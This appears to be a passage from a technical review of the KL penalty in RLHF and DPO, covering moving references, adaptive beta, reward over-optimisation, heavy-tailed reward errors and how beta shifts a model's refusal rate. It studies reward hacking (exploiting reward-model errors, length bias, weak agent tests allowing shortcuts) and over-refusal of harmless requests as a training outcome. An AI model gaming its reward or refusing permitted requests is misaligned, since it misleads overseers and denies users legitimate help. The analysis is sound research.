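Because the large reference model is used both to select tokens and to compute the penalty, these results do not separate the two effects. Token selection probably has the smaller effect. Selective-DPO still scored 19.3% with the 10-billion-parameter reference when it kept 80% of the tokens, and a method that distilled the same large model into the small one reached 20.3%. The best beta was 0.01, so a stronger reference does not always require a stronger penalty. Dong does not name the models, which makes the experiment hard to repeat.

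### References that move

A fixed reference can become outdated as training improves the model. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) presents trust-region DPO (TR-DPO), which updates the reference to follow the model during training. The "hard" version copies the trained model into the reference at fixed intervals. The "soft" version moves the reference's weights partway toward the trained model's after every step.

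The DPO loss flattens as a pair's log-ratio gap grows. They suspect that this can trap training in a phase where both responses become less likely and probability moves to text outside the dataset. Copying the trained model into the reference returns the gap to zero and restores the pair's full weight.

Updating the reference also lets the model drift further from the original. Suppose training reaches its optimum at a beta of 0.1, and the resulting model becomes the reference for a second full round with the same beta and reward. The final model is then proportional to Q(y) × exp(2r(y)/0.1), where Q is the original reference and r is the reward. This is also the optimum for a single round at a beta of 0.05, so in theory updating the reference has the same effect as lowering beta.

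Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, at several betas on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, and had GPT-4 rate the responses. At large divergences from the original SFT model, TR-DPO earned higher ratings than DPO did at the same divergence. TR-DPO's best rating was also higher than DPO's, though it occurred at a larger divergence. Since the two methods have equivalent optima, the advantage probably comes from the path that training takes.

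The gains on general benchmarks depended on the starting model:

| Starting model and method | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B after SFT, DPO | 18.2 | 15.9 |
| Same, soft TR-DPO | 27.3 | 21.3 |
| Same, hard TR-DPO | 27.7 | 20.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO | 40.3 | 32.6 |
| Same, soft TR-DPO | 43.5 | 34.7 |
| Same, hard TR-DPO | 42.8 | 32.4 |

Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO figures from another team's paper, but copied its set-up. Their own head-to-head tests gave less consistent results. With Pythia 6.9B, soft TR-DPO lost to DPO more often than it won on both dialogue and summarisation.

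Each soft update in the table made the reference a mix of 80% trained model and 20% previous reference, so after three updates less than 1% of the original SFT model remained. A KL penalty against this moving reference limits sudden changes but does almost nothing to preserve the original model's behaviour.

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, use a slower average in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. After each step, their reference keeps a share η of its old weights and takes the rest from the trained model. They analyse what happens when the reward keeps pushing the model in one direction. The model settles at a constant distance ahead of the reference, and both continue to move. It follows from their equations that the model's speed, as a fraction of its speed without a penalty, is

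(1 − η) / (1 − η + k)

where k is the product of the learning rate, beta and the sensitivity of the model's outputs to changes in that direction. If η is 0.99 and k is 0.09, the model moves at a tenth of its unpenalised speed. A fixed reference corresponds to an η of 1, which brings the model to a stop. So a fixed reference limits distance, while a moving one limits speed. (If k exceeds 1 + η, training becomes unstable, which puts a ceiling on beta.)

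Zhang and Ba's method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 50.8% with GRPO to 53.9%. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, the score of a 3-billion-parameter model that uses a search engine rose from 29.7% to 45.8%. Both results also include a new estimator of the KL divergence, so the gains can't be attributed to the moving reference alone. Elastic Reset, a 2023 method from Noukhovitch and colleagues, also maintains a moving average during training but, as Zhang and Ba note, doesn't use it as the reference.

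Some recent recipes for tool-using models restrict only the drift from the copy of the model that generated the training samples. Lambert explains that in long tasks, this short-term drift causes more trouble than distance from the starting model. He and his colleagues found that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe in an agent that works in a computer terminal, but it also lowered the reward, so their final recipe set beta to zero.

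### Anchoring to correct answers

In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) replace the KL penalty with examples from the reference model. They first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems without the penalty until its score on a separate test, the 2024 AIME competition, began to fall. They then resumed training from the best checkpoint, which they also used as the reference model.

Betas of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the decline. A beta of 1 prevented it but also stopped the model from improving. Using the original pretrained model as the reference made performance fall quickly, which fits the principle that the penalty also preserves the reference's weaknesses.

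Raising beta greatly reduced the usual KL divergence, KL(trained‖reference), but KL(reference‖trained) fell much more slowly. Huang and colleagues conclude that the trained model was losing many of the reference model's solution methods while still producing text the reference might write. The usual penalty increases little when this happens.

ARMOR counters it in two ways. For each problem, it adds one correct solution from the reference to the group of solutions the model trains on. It also optimises a weighted mixture of the trained model and the reference, which allows larger updates on tokens that the reference considers likely. Because it adds only correct solutions, the method avoids teaching the model the reference's wrong answers. Ordinary preference training has no such check on correctness, and a reward model used as the check would let through wrong answers that it misjudged.

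The average score on three mathematics tests rose from 40.58% at the best earlier checkpoint to 45.77%. For Qwen3-8B-Base, it rose from 45.61% to 54.32%. The researchers used AIME 2024 to choose the checkpoints, which inflates the result on that test, but scores on the other two also rose. With a different underlying training algorithm, the average gain was only 1.69 points, and scores on general science and knowledge questions fell slightly.

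The model eventually collapsed without the reference's solutions. It remained stable without the mixture but stopped improving sooner. Replacing the reference with the current model every 80, 120 or 160 steps worked better than keeping the reference fixed. ARMOR could also restore the performance of a model that had already declined, but the final score was higher when it started from the best checkpoint.

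### Setting a budget

A fixed beta sets the price of each nat of drift and leaves the amount of drift to training. A KL budget does the reverse. Ziegler and colleagues introduced a budget because runs with the same beta but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. Their controller measures the divergence during training and adjusts beta:

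error = (measured KL − budget) / budget, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new beta = old beta × (1 + 0.1 × error)

In one set of runs the budget was 8 nats. Suppose the measured divergence is 12 nats, or 50% above budget. The raw error is 0.5, which the limit cuts to 0.2. Multiplying by the gain of 0.1 gives 0.02, so beta rises by 2%, for example from 0.1 to 0.102. The limit prevents a single noisy measurement from changing beta sharply, but it also makes the controller slow. Doubling beta takes about 35 updates at the maximum rate.

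The controller is also useful when the scale of the reward is unfamiliar. If the reference model assigns equal probability to two responses, their rewards differ by 1, and beta is 1, the optimal model is 0.11 nats from the reference. Doubling all the rewards increases that distance to 0.33 nats if beta stays fixed, while a controller with a budget of 0.11 nats would double beta and keep the optimal model unchanged.

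This kind of budget is a target rather than a ceiling. When the divergence is below 8 nats, the controller lowers beta, which lets the model drift further whether or not the extra drift is useful. A fixed budget also allows less drift per token in longer responses. The runs with a budget of 8 nats produced 24-token continuations, which allows a third of a nat per token, but the same budget spread over a 1,000-token answer allows only 0.008 nats per token.

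Adjusting beta to stay near a chosen divergence is older than its use in language models. According to Lambert, an early version of PPO did this by doubling or halving beta. He reports that developers who still use a penalty have mostly gone back to a small fixed beta, and that TRL, a widely used training library, has removed its adaptive controller.

### Changing beta during DPO

Standard DPO does not generate responses during training, so it does not directly measure the divergence that a controller would need as input. Researchers have therefore looked for other signals, mostly in the preference pairs.

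Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, set beta for each batch using the logged margin, which is beta times the log-ratio gap. They raise beta when the batch's average margin is above the running average and lower it when it is below. They reason that the model learns little from pairs with a large margin, which are easy to tell apart, so it should change less on them. They also filter out some of the pairs with unusual margins, keeping 80% of each batch.

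They tested the method on Pythia models, with GPT-4 comparing the models' replies with the preferred replies in a dialogue dataset:

| Method | Win rate, 410M model (%) | Win rate, 2.8B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.19 | 51.51 |
| Changing beta only | 27.15 | 55.19 |
| Filtering only | 29.03 | 53.42 |
| Both | 30.18 | 57.07 |

For the smaller model, most of the improvement came from filtering. On AlpacaEval 2, the full method raised Llama 3 8B Instruct from 40.44% to 43.38%. Liu and colleagues gained 2.2 points on the same benchmark just by lowering Mistral's fixed beta from 0.1 to 0.01, so a thorough search for the best fixed beta might achieve much of what a changing beta does.

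Setting beta separately for each pair worked worse than using a fixed beta. In a test where 40% of the pairs had artificially large differences in quality, DPO won 29.15% of comparisons with a fixed beta, 34.92% with a beta set for each batch and 16.82% with a beta set for each pair. Wu and colleagues blame outliers, which receive extreme betas when there is no averaging.

In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) nevertheless got a separate beta for each pair to work. Their method, ε-DPO, mixes scores as DeRa does to estimate how the model would behave with a slightly higher or lower beta. It raises or lowers beta for a pair if doing so would separate the two responses more clearly, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Each change is small, and the average beta across the batch becomes the starting value for the next step. The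 calculation reuses scores that DPO already needs.

With Llama 3 8B Instruct, ε-DPO scored 46.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 36.7% on Arena-Hard, compared with 40.3% and 32.6% for DPO. Both methods scored 8.0 on MT-Bench. Lee and colleagues took the DPO figures from an earlier paper. They also compared ε-DPO with TR-DPO by training Gemma 2 2B at four betas. TR-DPO moved further from the original reference than DPO did, and it performed worse than ε-DPO at the same divergence.

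The two dynamic methods tend to move beta in opposite directions. Wu and colleagues raise it for pairs with large margins, to limit the change from easy pairs, while Lee and colleagues' ε-DPO tends to raise it for pairs with small margins, to learn more from confusing ones. A higher beta can serve either aim because it gives an undecided pair more weight in the update but also reduces the change needed to fit it. Both methods' papers report improvements, so the evidence doesn't yet show which pairs need a higher beta.

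*Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs* (Chai, 2026) combines a signal from the data with a KL budget. Its method, DualLoop-DPO, raises beta temporarily when the model is uncertain about a batch. A slower adjustment raises beta when a moving average of the KL divergence exceeds the budget. Chai writes that a high beta causes drift, whereas in the penalised objective it limits drift. A high beta can enlarge the first updates, but the slower adjustment works only because a higher beta eventually reduces drift.

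Two AI judges preferred DualLoop-DPO's answers to those of a model trained with a fixed beta of 0.2 in 86% of comparisons. This is weak evidence because Chai trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 300 pairs with one random seed, and 0.2 was the highest of only three fixed betas tried, so a higher value might have done better. The 86% win rate is also hard to reconcile with the two models' similar results against the original model: the fixed-beta version won 88% of comparisons on 50 prompts, and DualLoop-DPO won 87% on 200. On safety prompts, the judges preferred DualLoop-DPO to the original model only 30.5% of the time.

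### What an average can hide

A KL budget usually applies to an average over prompts, which can stay low while the model's behavior changes completely on a few of them. Suppose the reference model refuses a certain kind of harmless request 1% of the time, and training makes the model refuse it every time. The divergence on those prompts is ln(100), or 4.6 nats. If they make up 1% of all prompts and nothing else changes, the average is 0.046 nats. With a budget of 0.05 nats, Ziegler and colleagues' controller would lower beta slightly, which weakens the penalty.

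The penalised objective itself pushes the model to drift unevenly, moving furthest from the reference on prompts where the reward differs most between responses. For example, if two responses are equally likely under the reference model and beta is 1, a reward gap of 1 leads to a divergence of 0.11 nats, while a gap of 4 leads to 0.60. This is efficient if the reward is accurate, but if the reward model has a large error on a narrow class of prompts, the drift will be concentrated there.

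Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern among tokens. As they lowered beta, the probabilities of a small set of tokens changed drastically while most changed much less. The token that ends a response lost the most probability, and the models' answers grew longer. They conclude that a penalty on whole responses does not effectively prevent extreme changes to individual tokens. They averaged over prompts, so their results support the concern about uneven drift but don't show how much individual prompts differ. Developers could check for such differences by recording the divergence separately for different kinds of prompt, such as harmless questions about medicines or weapons, and looking at the largest values as well as the mean.

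## Over-optimisation: what the penalty is meant to prevent

A reward model is most reliable on text that resembles the examples its labellers compared. Training against it changes the language model's outputs until they no longer resemble those examples. Over-optimisation occurs when the measured reward keeps rising but true quality stops improving or falls. The standard reason for the KL penalty is to prevent this. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, adds the penalty because a model trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Experiments confirm that quality falls when a model drifts too far from its starting point, but they offer much less evidence that the penalty makes a given amount of drift safer.

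### Why a learned reward stops tracking quality

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, using reward models that had learned from people's comparisons of summaries. To test the reward models, they asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits. The larger of their two main reward models scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it at a similar rate, 84.1%. When the edit also shortened the summary, the reward model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

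This bias towards length does little harm while the summaries being compared are about equally long. Once the model is trained to maximise the score, however, it can easily raise the score by adding words.

Independent noise in the reward has a milder effect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) considers a measured reward that equals true quality plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed with the same variance, each extra point of measured reward brings half a point of true quality, so quality rises more slowly than the measured reward but never falls. It falls only if the errors grow as outputs become more unusual. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other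 experiments, where optimised models gave very long answers to questions that called for short ones.

### The rise and fall of true quality

Stiennon and colleagues demonstrated the reversal with human judges. They trained several summarisers against an early version of their reward model, each with a different beta, and asked labellers to compare the results with summaries by the posts' own authors. Training improved the summaries when a high beta kept the model close to the reference. As beta fell and the models moved further away, the reward model predicted further improvement, but the labellers' ratings dropped. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. One model was about 250 nats from the reference. Over the task's limit of 48 tokens, that is more than 5 nats per token, so on (geometric) average each token was about 180 times as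 likely under the trained model as under the reference.

Human judgements are too expensive for tracing such curves in detail, so Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the true quality. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team trained smaller reward models on 90% of them. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked the gold score. They used both reinforcement learning, mostly with no KL penalty, and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one the smaller reward model scores highest.

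The gold score rose and then fell under both methods. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b for constants fitted to each reward model. (The paper calls them alpha and beta, but its beta is not the weight on the penalty.) The formulas in the second column fitted the results, and the other columns follow from them:

| Method | Gain in true reward | Value of d at the peak | Divergence at which the gain is gone |
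|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d × (a − b × d) | a / (2b) | 4 times the divergence at the peak |
| Reinforcement learning | d × (a − b × ln d) | exp(a/b − 1) | 7.4 times the divergence at the peak |

If quality and error were independent and normal, the quality of the tilted reference would grow in proportion to d. The constant a describes this gain, and b describes the losses that eventually exceed it.

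Larger reward models had a smaller b, so quality peaked later and higher. Training the reward models on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data. A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at nearly the same divergence.

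Best-of-n sampling moves the output distribution far less than reinforcement learning does. Picking the best of 1,000 responses produces a KL divergence of only 5.9 nats, and picking the best of 60,000 produces 10. A KL budget that is safe for one method can therefore be too large for another.

The curves also cannot show errors caused by a difference between what labellers choose and what people want, because the gold model defines true quality.

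### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues compared several values of beta and found that the gold score depended only on the divergence, with or without the penalty, so the penalty did not make drift safer. A higher beta made the model settle closer to its starting point, which had the same effect on quality as ending an unpenalised run early. The penalty did raise the measured reward at a given divergence, so it widened the gap between measured and true quality.

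On this evidence, a developer could do as well without the penalty by saving copies of the model during training and choosing the best one. Either way, someone has to judge the outputs, because the measured reward keeps rising after their quality has peaked.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings. PPO, their training method, also limits how much the model can change in one update, which slows its drift from the starting point even when beta is zero. They could not explain why this indirect limit seemed to lead to less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty.

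New human labels can move the peak, which beta cannot do. Ziegler and colleagues had already retrained their reward model during some runs, using labels for the model's latest outputs. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that a and b stay constant and that d adds up across rounds. Under these assumptions, splitting training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds b × d × ln k to the true reward. A single round gains b × d at its peak, so four rounds over the same total distance would multiply that gain by 1 + ln 4, or about 2.4.

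### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty fails completely for some kinds of reward error. Whether it fails depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size increases. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

A model could behave exactly like the reference, except that with probability 10/t it gives a response whose reward is above a high threshold t purely because of error. These responses add at least 10 points to its average reward. The table shows the KL divergence this requires when the reference's rewards have a heavy tail, exceeding t with probability 1/t³, and when they have a light tail, exceeding t with probability e^−t.

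| Threshold t | How often the model exceeds it | Divergence, heavy tail (nats) | Divergence, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the divergence shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. For any value of beta, some model has an enormous reward and almost no penalty, but its true quality is about the same as the reference's because it nearly always behaves like the reference. With the light tail, the same 10 points of reward always require about 10 nats of divergence.

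The formula for the tilted reference also fails when the upper tail is heavy. It divides by Z, the reference's average of exp(r/β), which is then infinite at every β, so the penalised objective has no optimum. *Terminal-RSI* (2026), a paper on training agents, lists a finite Z among its conditions for using the formula.

The theorem shows that such models exist, but it does not show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase reward and divergence together. They are more pessimistic about a KL budget, because when the divergence is capped, quality can improve only so far, while more extreme errors can keep raising the reward. The problem cannot arise if the reward is bounded.

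They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of ordinary text from a chat model looked roughly normal, and those of random tokens were either light-tailed or ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that one of the reward models would score very highly. The best one scored only about 2 points above the chat model's average, and the chat model was so unlikely to write it that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02 points. The search could cover only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, but it found no sign that these reward models have the fatal kind of error.

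The same paper proves that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal model's quality grows without bound as beta approaches zero. The best penalty would then be the weakest one possible, so a KL penalty is unnecessary under these conditions, and it cannot prevent the failure when tails are heavy.

Gao and colleagues' results must therefore have another explanation, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that the reward model's errors depend on the quality of the response. In one of their examples, the reward model makes large errors on middling responses and none on very good or very bad ones. Middling responses then get the highest scores, so selecting more strongly for reward cannot raise quality above that range. Length bias is also an error that depends on quality once answers are too long, because extra words then raise the score and lower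 the quality. The penalty helps against such errors, but only because it stops the model early.

### Unbounded drift in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its loss has a related weakness. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argued that the KL term can fail to constrain DPO when one response in a pair always wins. For such a pair, the loss falls whenever the log-ratio gap G increases, whether beta is 0.1, 100 or any other positive value, so the best fit is an infinite gap, with zero probability on the rejected response.

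A preference dataset usually records one verdict per pair, even where a second labeller might have disagreed, so fixed winners are the normal case. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. If a pair had many verdicts split in that proportion, the best gap would be finite, but a single recorded verdict makes it infinite. Standard RLHF is less exposed to this problem because a trained reward model gives finite scores, which lead to a finite gap.

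Beta still matters in practice because training runs are finite. A pair's influence on the model is proportional to σ(−βG), which falls to 1% when G reaches 46 nats at a beta of 0.1, or 9 nats at a beta of 0.5. A higher beta therefore makes learning from the pair fade while the model is much closer to the reference, though it never sets a firm limit on how far the model can move.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the DPO loss with a squared error. In one common form, the loss is (τ × G − 1/2)², where τ corresponds to beta. This loss is lowest when the gap G is 1/(2τ), or 5 nats at a τ of 0.1, and rises if the gap widens further.

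*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO limits only the odds between the two responses. Training could make both a thousand times less likely without changing those odds, and the lost probability could go to any other text. The same can happen with DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible responses, in which one labeller prefers the first to the second and another prefers the reverse. Splitting all the probability equally between those two responses minimises the DPO loss, but moving almost all of it to the third response, which no one has judged, also minimises it. In the paper's small simulation with a single preference pair, DPO, IPO and a third method, SLiC, all moved substantial probability to sequences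 outside the data.

### Over-optimisation in DPO-type methods

The same paper tested all three methods on the Reddit summarisation task, using Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of beta. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As beta fell and the divergence grew, the win rate rose and then declined, as it does in RLHF. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted them about equally well.

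With low betas, the models did best after a quarter of the data, then got worse as their divergence increased. This matters in practice because developers often run DPO for at least one full pass. The smallest model drifted furthest and started to decline almost immediately. IPO ended closer to the reference than the other methods at the same setting, and with the largest model it showed little or no over-optimisation. So a loss with a finite target seems to help, although it leaves the freedom described above.

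Length explained only part of the decline. Correcting for it changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but did not remove the peak. Neither the training loss nor the model's accuracy in ranking pairs predicted the win rate among models of the same size, so these statistics were little help in finding the peak.

Several recipes add an SFT loss to keep the preferred responses likely. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) examined whether keeping them likely helps in *Understanding Likelihood Over-Optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss similar to SLiC, trying six settings of each. Models that gave the preferred responses a higher probability did not reliably win more comparisons, and some won fewer. Wider gaps between the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses did not reliably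 help either. Under DPO and IPO, runs with very wide gaps began to lose quality after about 1,000 steps.

The decline did have two warning signs, both easy to record during training. One was a fall in the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability among them. The other was a fall in those tokens' combined probability, which means more of the output comes from unlikely tokens. However, the judge in these experiments was a reward model, so the results may reflect some of its errors.

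### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose changing the penalty instead of its weight. Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), adds a chi-squared divergence to the KL divergence. The KL divergence averages ln(P(y)/Q(y)) over the trained model's responses, while the chi-squared divergence averages P(y)/Q(y) and subtracts 1. If training raises a response's probability from one in a million to 1%, the KL divergence is 0.08 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100.

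This sensitivity to rare responses matters because of a standard inequality:

change in the average of a quantity ≤ √( chi-squared divergence × variance of the quantity under the reference )

The quantity can be the reward model's error. If this error varies little across the reference model's outputs, a small chi-squared divergence guarantees that the average error on the trained model's outputs is close to the average on the reference model's. A small KL divergence does not guarantee this, as the heavy-tailed example shows.

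One line of code changes the DPO loss, replacing ln(P/Q) with P/Q + ln(P/Q). Suppose a very rare response earns one more point of reward than a common response whose probability barely changes. At a beta of 0.1, the optimum under the KL penalty makes the rare response 22,000 times as likely as before, while the optimum under the combined penalty makes it about 9 times as likely.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that the amount of preference data χPO needs to match any given model depends on how well the data cover that model's responses. In earlier theory for a simplified setting, the amount that ordinary DPO and PPO need depends on the worst-covered model that training could produce. The χPO guarantee also means that, with enough data, χPO will not end up much worse than the reference. Huang, Zhan and colleagues show that adding an SFT loss to DPO does not achieve this in general.

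The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the response pairs come from the reference model. The paper also proves that no method can offer the same guarantee for more general preferences. The experiments compare χPO with DPO on the Reddit summarisation task, so they do not test χPO's effect on refusals. A better penalty also does not correct labels that reward the wrong behaviour, such as the copying that Ziegler and colleagues' labellers favoured.

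### Recipes without a KL penalty

While some researchers try to strengthen the penalty, many recipes for reasoning models and agents from 2025 and 2026 omit it. Lambert lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among them, and *Terminal-RSI* also sets beta to zero. These recipes rely mainly on rewards from automatic checks. A test of whether a program works gives the same result however unusual the code looks, so, unlike a learned reward, it doesn't become less accurate as the model moves further from the reference. A pass-or-fail reward is also bounded, so it can't have heavy tails.

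Automatic checks can have errors too. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) built 13,565 tasks for training agents that work in a computer terminal. A language model reviewed the checks and judged that 76.4% of the tasks had checks too weak to enforce a correct solution and 10.9% gave away the answer. The team then had the model repair the faulty tasks. Training on the unrepaired tasks raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench Lite, a set of terminal tasks, from 49.4% to 59.8%, while training on the repaired ones raised it to 65.6%. The team thinks the repairs removed shortcuts, which amounts to dealing with over-optimisation by correcting the reward.

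A penalty on whole responses is also awkward when agents' tasks are long. An attempt in this project could run to 65,536 tokens. At 0.01 nats per token, the divergence would total 655 nats, so even a beta of 0.005 would subtract 3.3 points, which would outweigh a reward of 1 point for solving the task.

Drift between the model in training and the copy that generates its attempts is a more immediate problem. The copy lags behind, and differences in software and rounding also lead the two to assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Ivison and colleagues exclude tokens on which the two differ too much, and they compute the model's final layer at higher precision to reduce the mismatch. Runs still often collapsed after 300 steps, though fixing unreliable infrastructure sometimes let them continue smoothly to 1,000.

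Lambert, who co-wrote the paper, reports that a small KL penalty eased these collapses but lowered the reward somewhat. This trade-off is between stability and learning speed, and it provides little evidence about over-optimisation of a learned reward.

### Why learned safety rewards are different

No program can check whether a refusal was justified, so the score has to come from a reward model or a language model acting as judge. Either can make errors that depend on features of the text. For example, a reward model may learn from dangerous prompts to score refusals highly, then do the same for harmless prompts that use similar words. Over-refusal can then be a form of over-optimisation, with harmlessness as the measured reward.

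The substitutes for a KL penalty in agent training don't address this. Excluding tokens to which the generating and training copies of the model assign very different probabilities keeps each update reliable, but a long series of reliable updates can still move the model far from the reference, where it produces text that the reward model scores inaccurately. Limiting the safety score to a range such as 0 to 1 removes heavy tails but doesn't correct errors such as scoring refusals too highly. Ivison and colleagues could have a model rewrite a weak test, but correcting a safety reward requires new judgements about which requests should be answered.

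Developers who train on both kinds of reward therefore have a reason to treat them separately, for example by setting beta to zero on mathematics and coding prompts and keeping a penalty on prompts that a learned reward model scores. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that the penalty would work mainly by limiting how far the model moves on those prompts, so people would still have to judge when it had moved far enough.

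## How beta moves the refusal rate

A KL penalty keeps a model's refusal rate near the reference model's, whether that rate is too high or too low. Lowering beta weakens the penalty, which can raise or lower the refusal rate on a prompt depending on whether the reward favours refusing or answering. The tilted reference gives a formula for the size of the change, but few experiments have tested it.

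### The refusal-odds formula

Take one prompt and sort every possible response into refusals and answers. Suppose for now that all refusals earn the same reward and all answers earn the same reward, and let d be the refusals' reward minus the answers'. Every response in a group is then reweighted by the same factor, so the tilted reference's formula for comparing two responses also holds for the two groups:

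T(refuse)/T(answer) = Q(refuse)/Q(answer) × exp( d/β )

For example, suppose the reference model is asked a harmless question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix and refuses 5% of the time, so the odds of refusing are 1 to 19. The table shows the optimal refusal rate when the reward slightly favours refusing and when it slightly favours answering.

| Beta | Refusals when d = +0.3 | Refusals when d = −0.3 | Average of the two |
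|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 6.6% | 3.8% | 5.2% |
| 0.1 | 51% | 0.3% | 26% |
| 0.05 | 95.5% | 0.01% | 48% |

Changing beta can therefore raise or lower the refusal rate. A lower beta strengthens the effect of the reward, whether that favours refusing or answering, while a higher beta keeps the model closer to the reference model's behaviour, including any over-refusal. If the reference model refused this question 95% of the time and answering earned 0.3 points more reward than refusing, a beta of 1 would leave the refusal rate at 93%, while a beta of 0.05 would cut it to 4.5%.

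Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 0.3 points means that labellers prefer the refusal only 57% of the time, yet at a beta of 0.05 the model almost always refuses.

Refusing becomes more likely than answering once d/β exceeds the logarithm of the reference model's odds of answering. Here that logarithm is 2.94, so the switch happens at a beta of about 0.10. Near that point, small changes in beta shift the refusal rate considerably, from 39% at a beta of 0.12 to 69% at 0.08. The same rule applies to any pair of responses, which helps explain why Liu and colleagues found that DPO seldom reversed the reference model's ranking of two responses unless beta was small.

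In the last column of the table, the reward model's errors cancel out because it favours refusing half of a set of similar prompts and answering the other half. At a beta of 0.05, the average refusal rate still rises from 5% to 48%, because the rate can rise by 95 percentage points on one half but fall by only 5 on the other. When the reference model seldom refuses and the penalty is weak, unbiased noise in the reward is enough to cause over-refusal.

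The same formula applies to harmful prompts, where refusing is right. If the reward is higher for refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, a lower beta raises refusals of harmful prompts and reduces refusals of harmless ones. If the reward is higher for refusing every prompt, a lower beta raises both. Refusals of harmful prompts rise in either case, so any test of beta has to measure both rates to tell the two cases apart.

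### When rewards vary within each group

Real refusals differ in tone and usefulness, and answers differ far more. The formula still holds if d is replaced by an effective advantage:

effective d = β × ln( average of exp(r/β) over refusals ) − β × ln( average of exp(r/β) over answers )

Both averages are over the reference model's responses. If the rewards within a group follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the group's term equals its mean reward plus s²/(2β). Because s²/(2β) grows as β falls, a weak penalty favours the group whose rewards vary more.

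Suppose refusals follow a template and all earn the same reward, 0.3 points above the average answer, while the answers' rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3. If the refusal rate again starts at 5%, it rises to 6.4% at a beta of 1 and peaks at 8.0% at 0.3, then falls to 5% at 0.15 and 1.2% at 0.1. It falls because a low beta concentrates the model on its best answers, which score higher than the template. A reward model that overrates one polished refusal could produce the opposite pattern.

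DPO can also depart from the formula because it learns from particular pairs of responses rather than from a reward for refusing. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) gives examples of unsafe prompts for which a model generated two refusals before DPO but complied afterward. A preference between two refusals contains no information about d. Training on such a pair can make both refusals less likely and shift probability to harmful answers.

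A model can learn a large log-ratio gap between a refusal and a harmful answer without changing its behaviour. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a one-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model, describes a DPO run on the model's own harmful responses paired with good refusals. At a beta of 0.1, the logged margin reached 1.0, a gap of 10 nats, and the model ranked nearly every training pair correctly, but the text it generated did not change. One possible reason is that refusals were very unlikely to begin with. If the reference model's probability of a refusal was one in a million, a gap of 10 nats would raise it only to about 2%.

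### What it costs to start refusing

Moving from refusing a prompt 5% of the time to refusing it 95% of the time costs at least

0.95 × ln(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.95) = 2.65 nats

This is a small divergence for a complete reversal of behaviour. Drifting by 0.01 nats per token over a 265-token answer adds up to the same amount, and a user might not notice the difference. At a beta of 0.1, the penalty for the reversal is 0.265 points of reward. With d at 0.3, the reversal raises reward by 0.27 points, slightly more than the penalty, even though it goes past the optimum of 51%. Halving beta halves the penalty and leaves a clear net gain.

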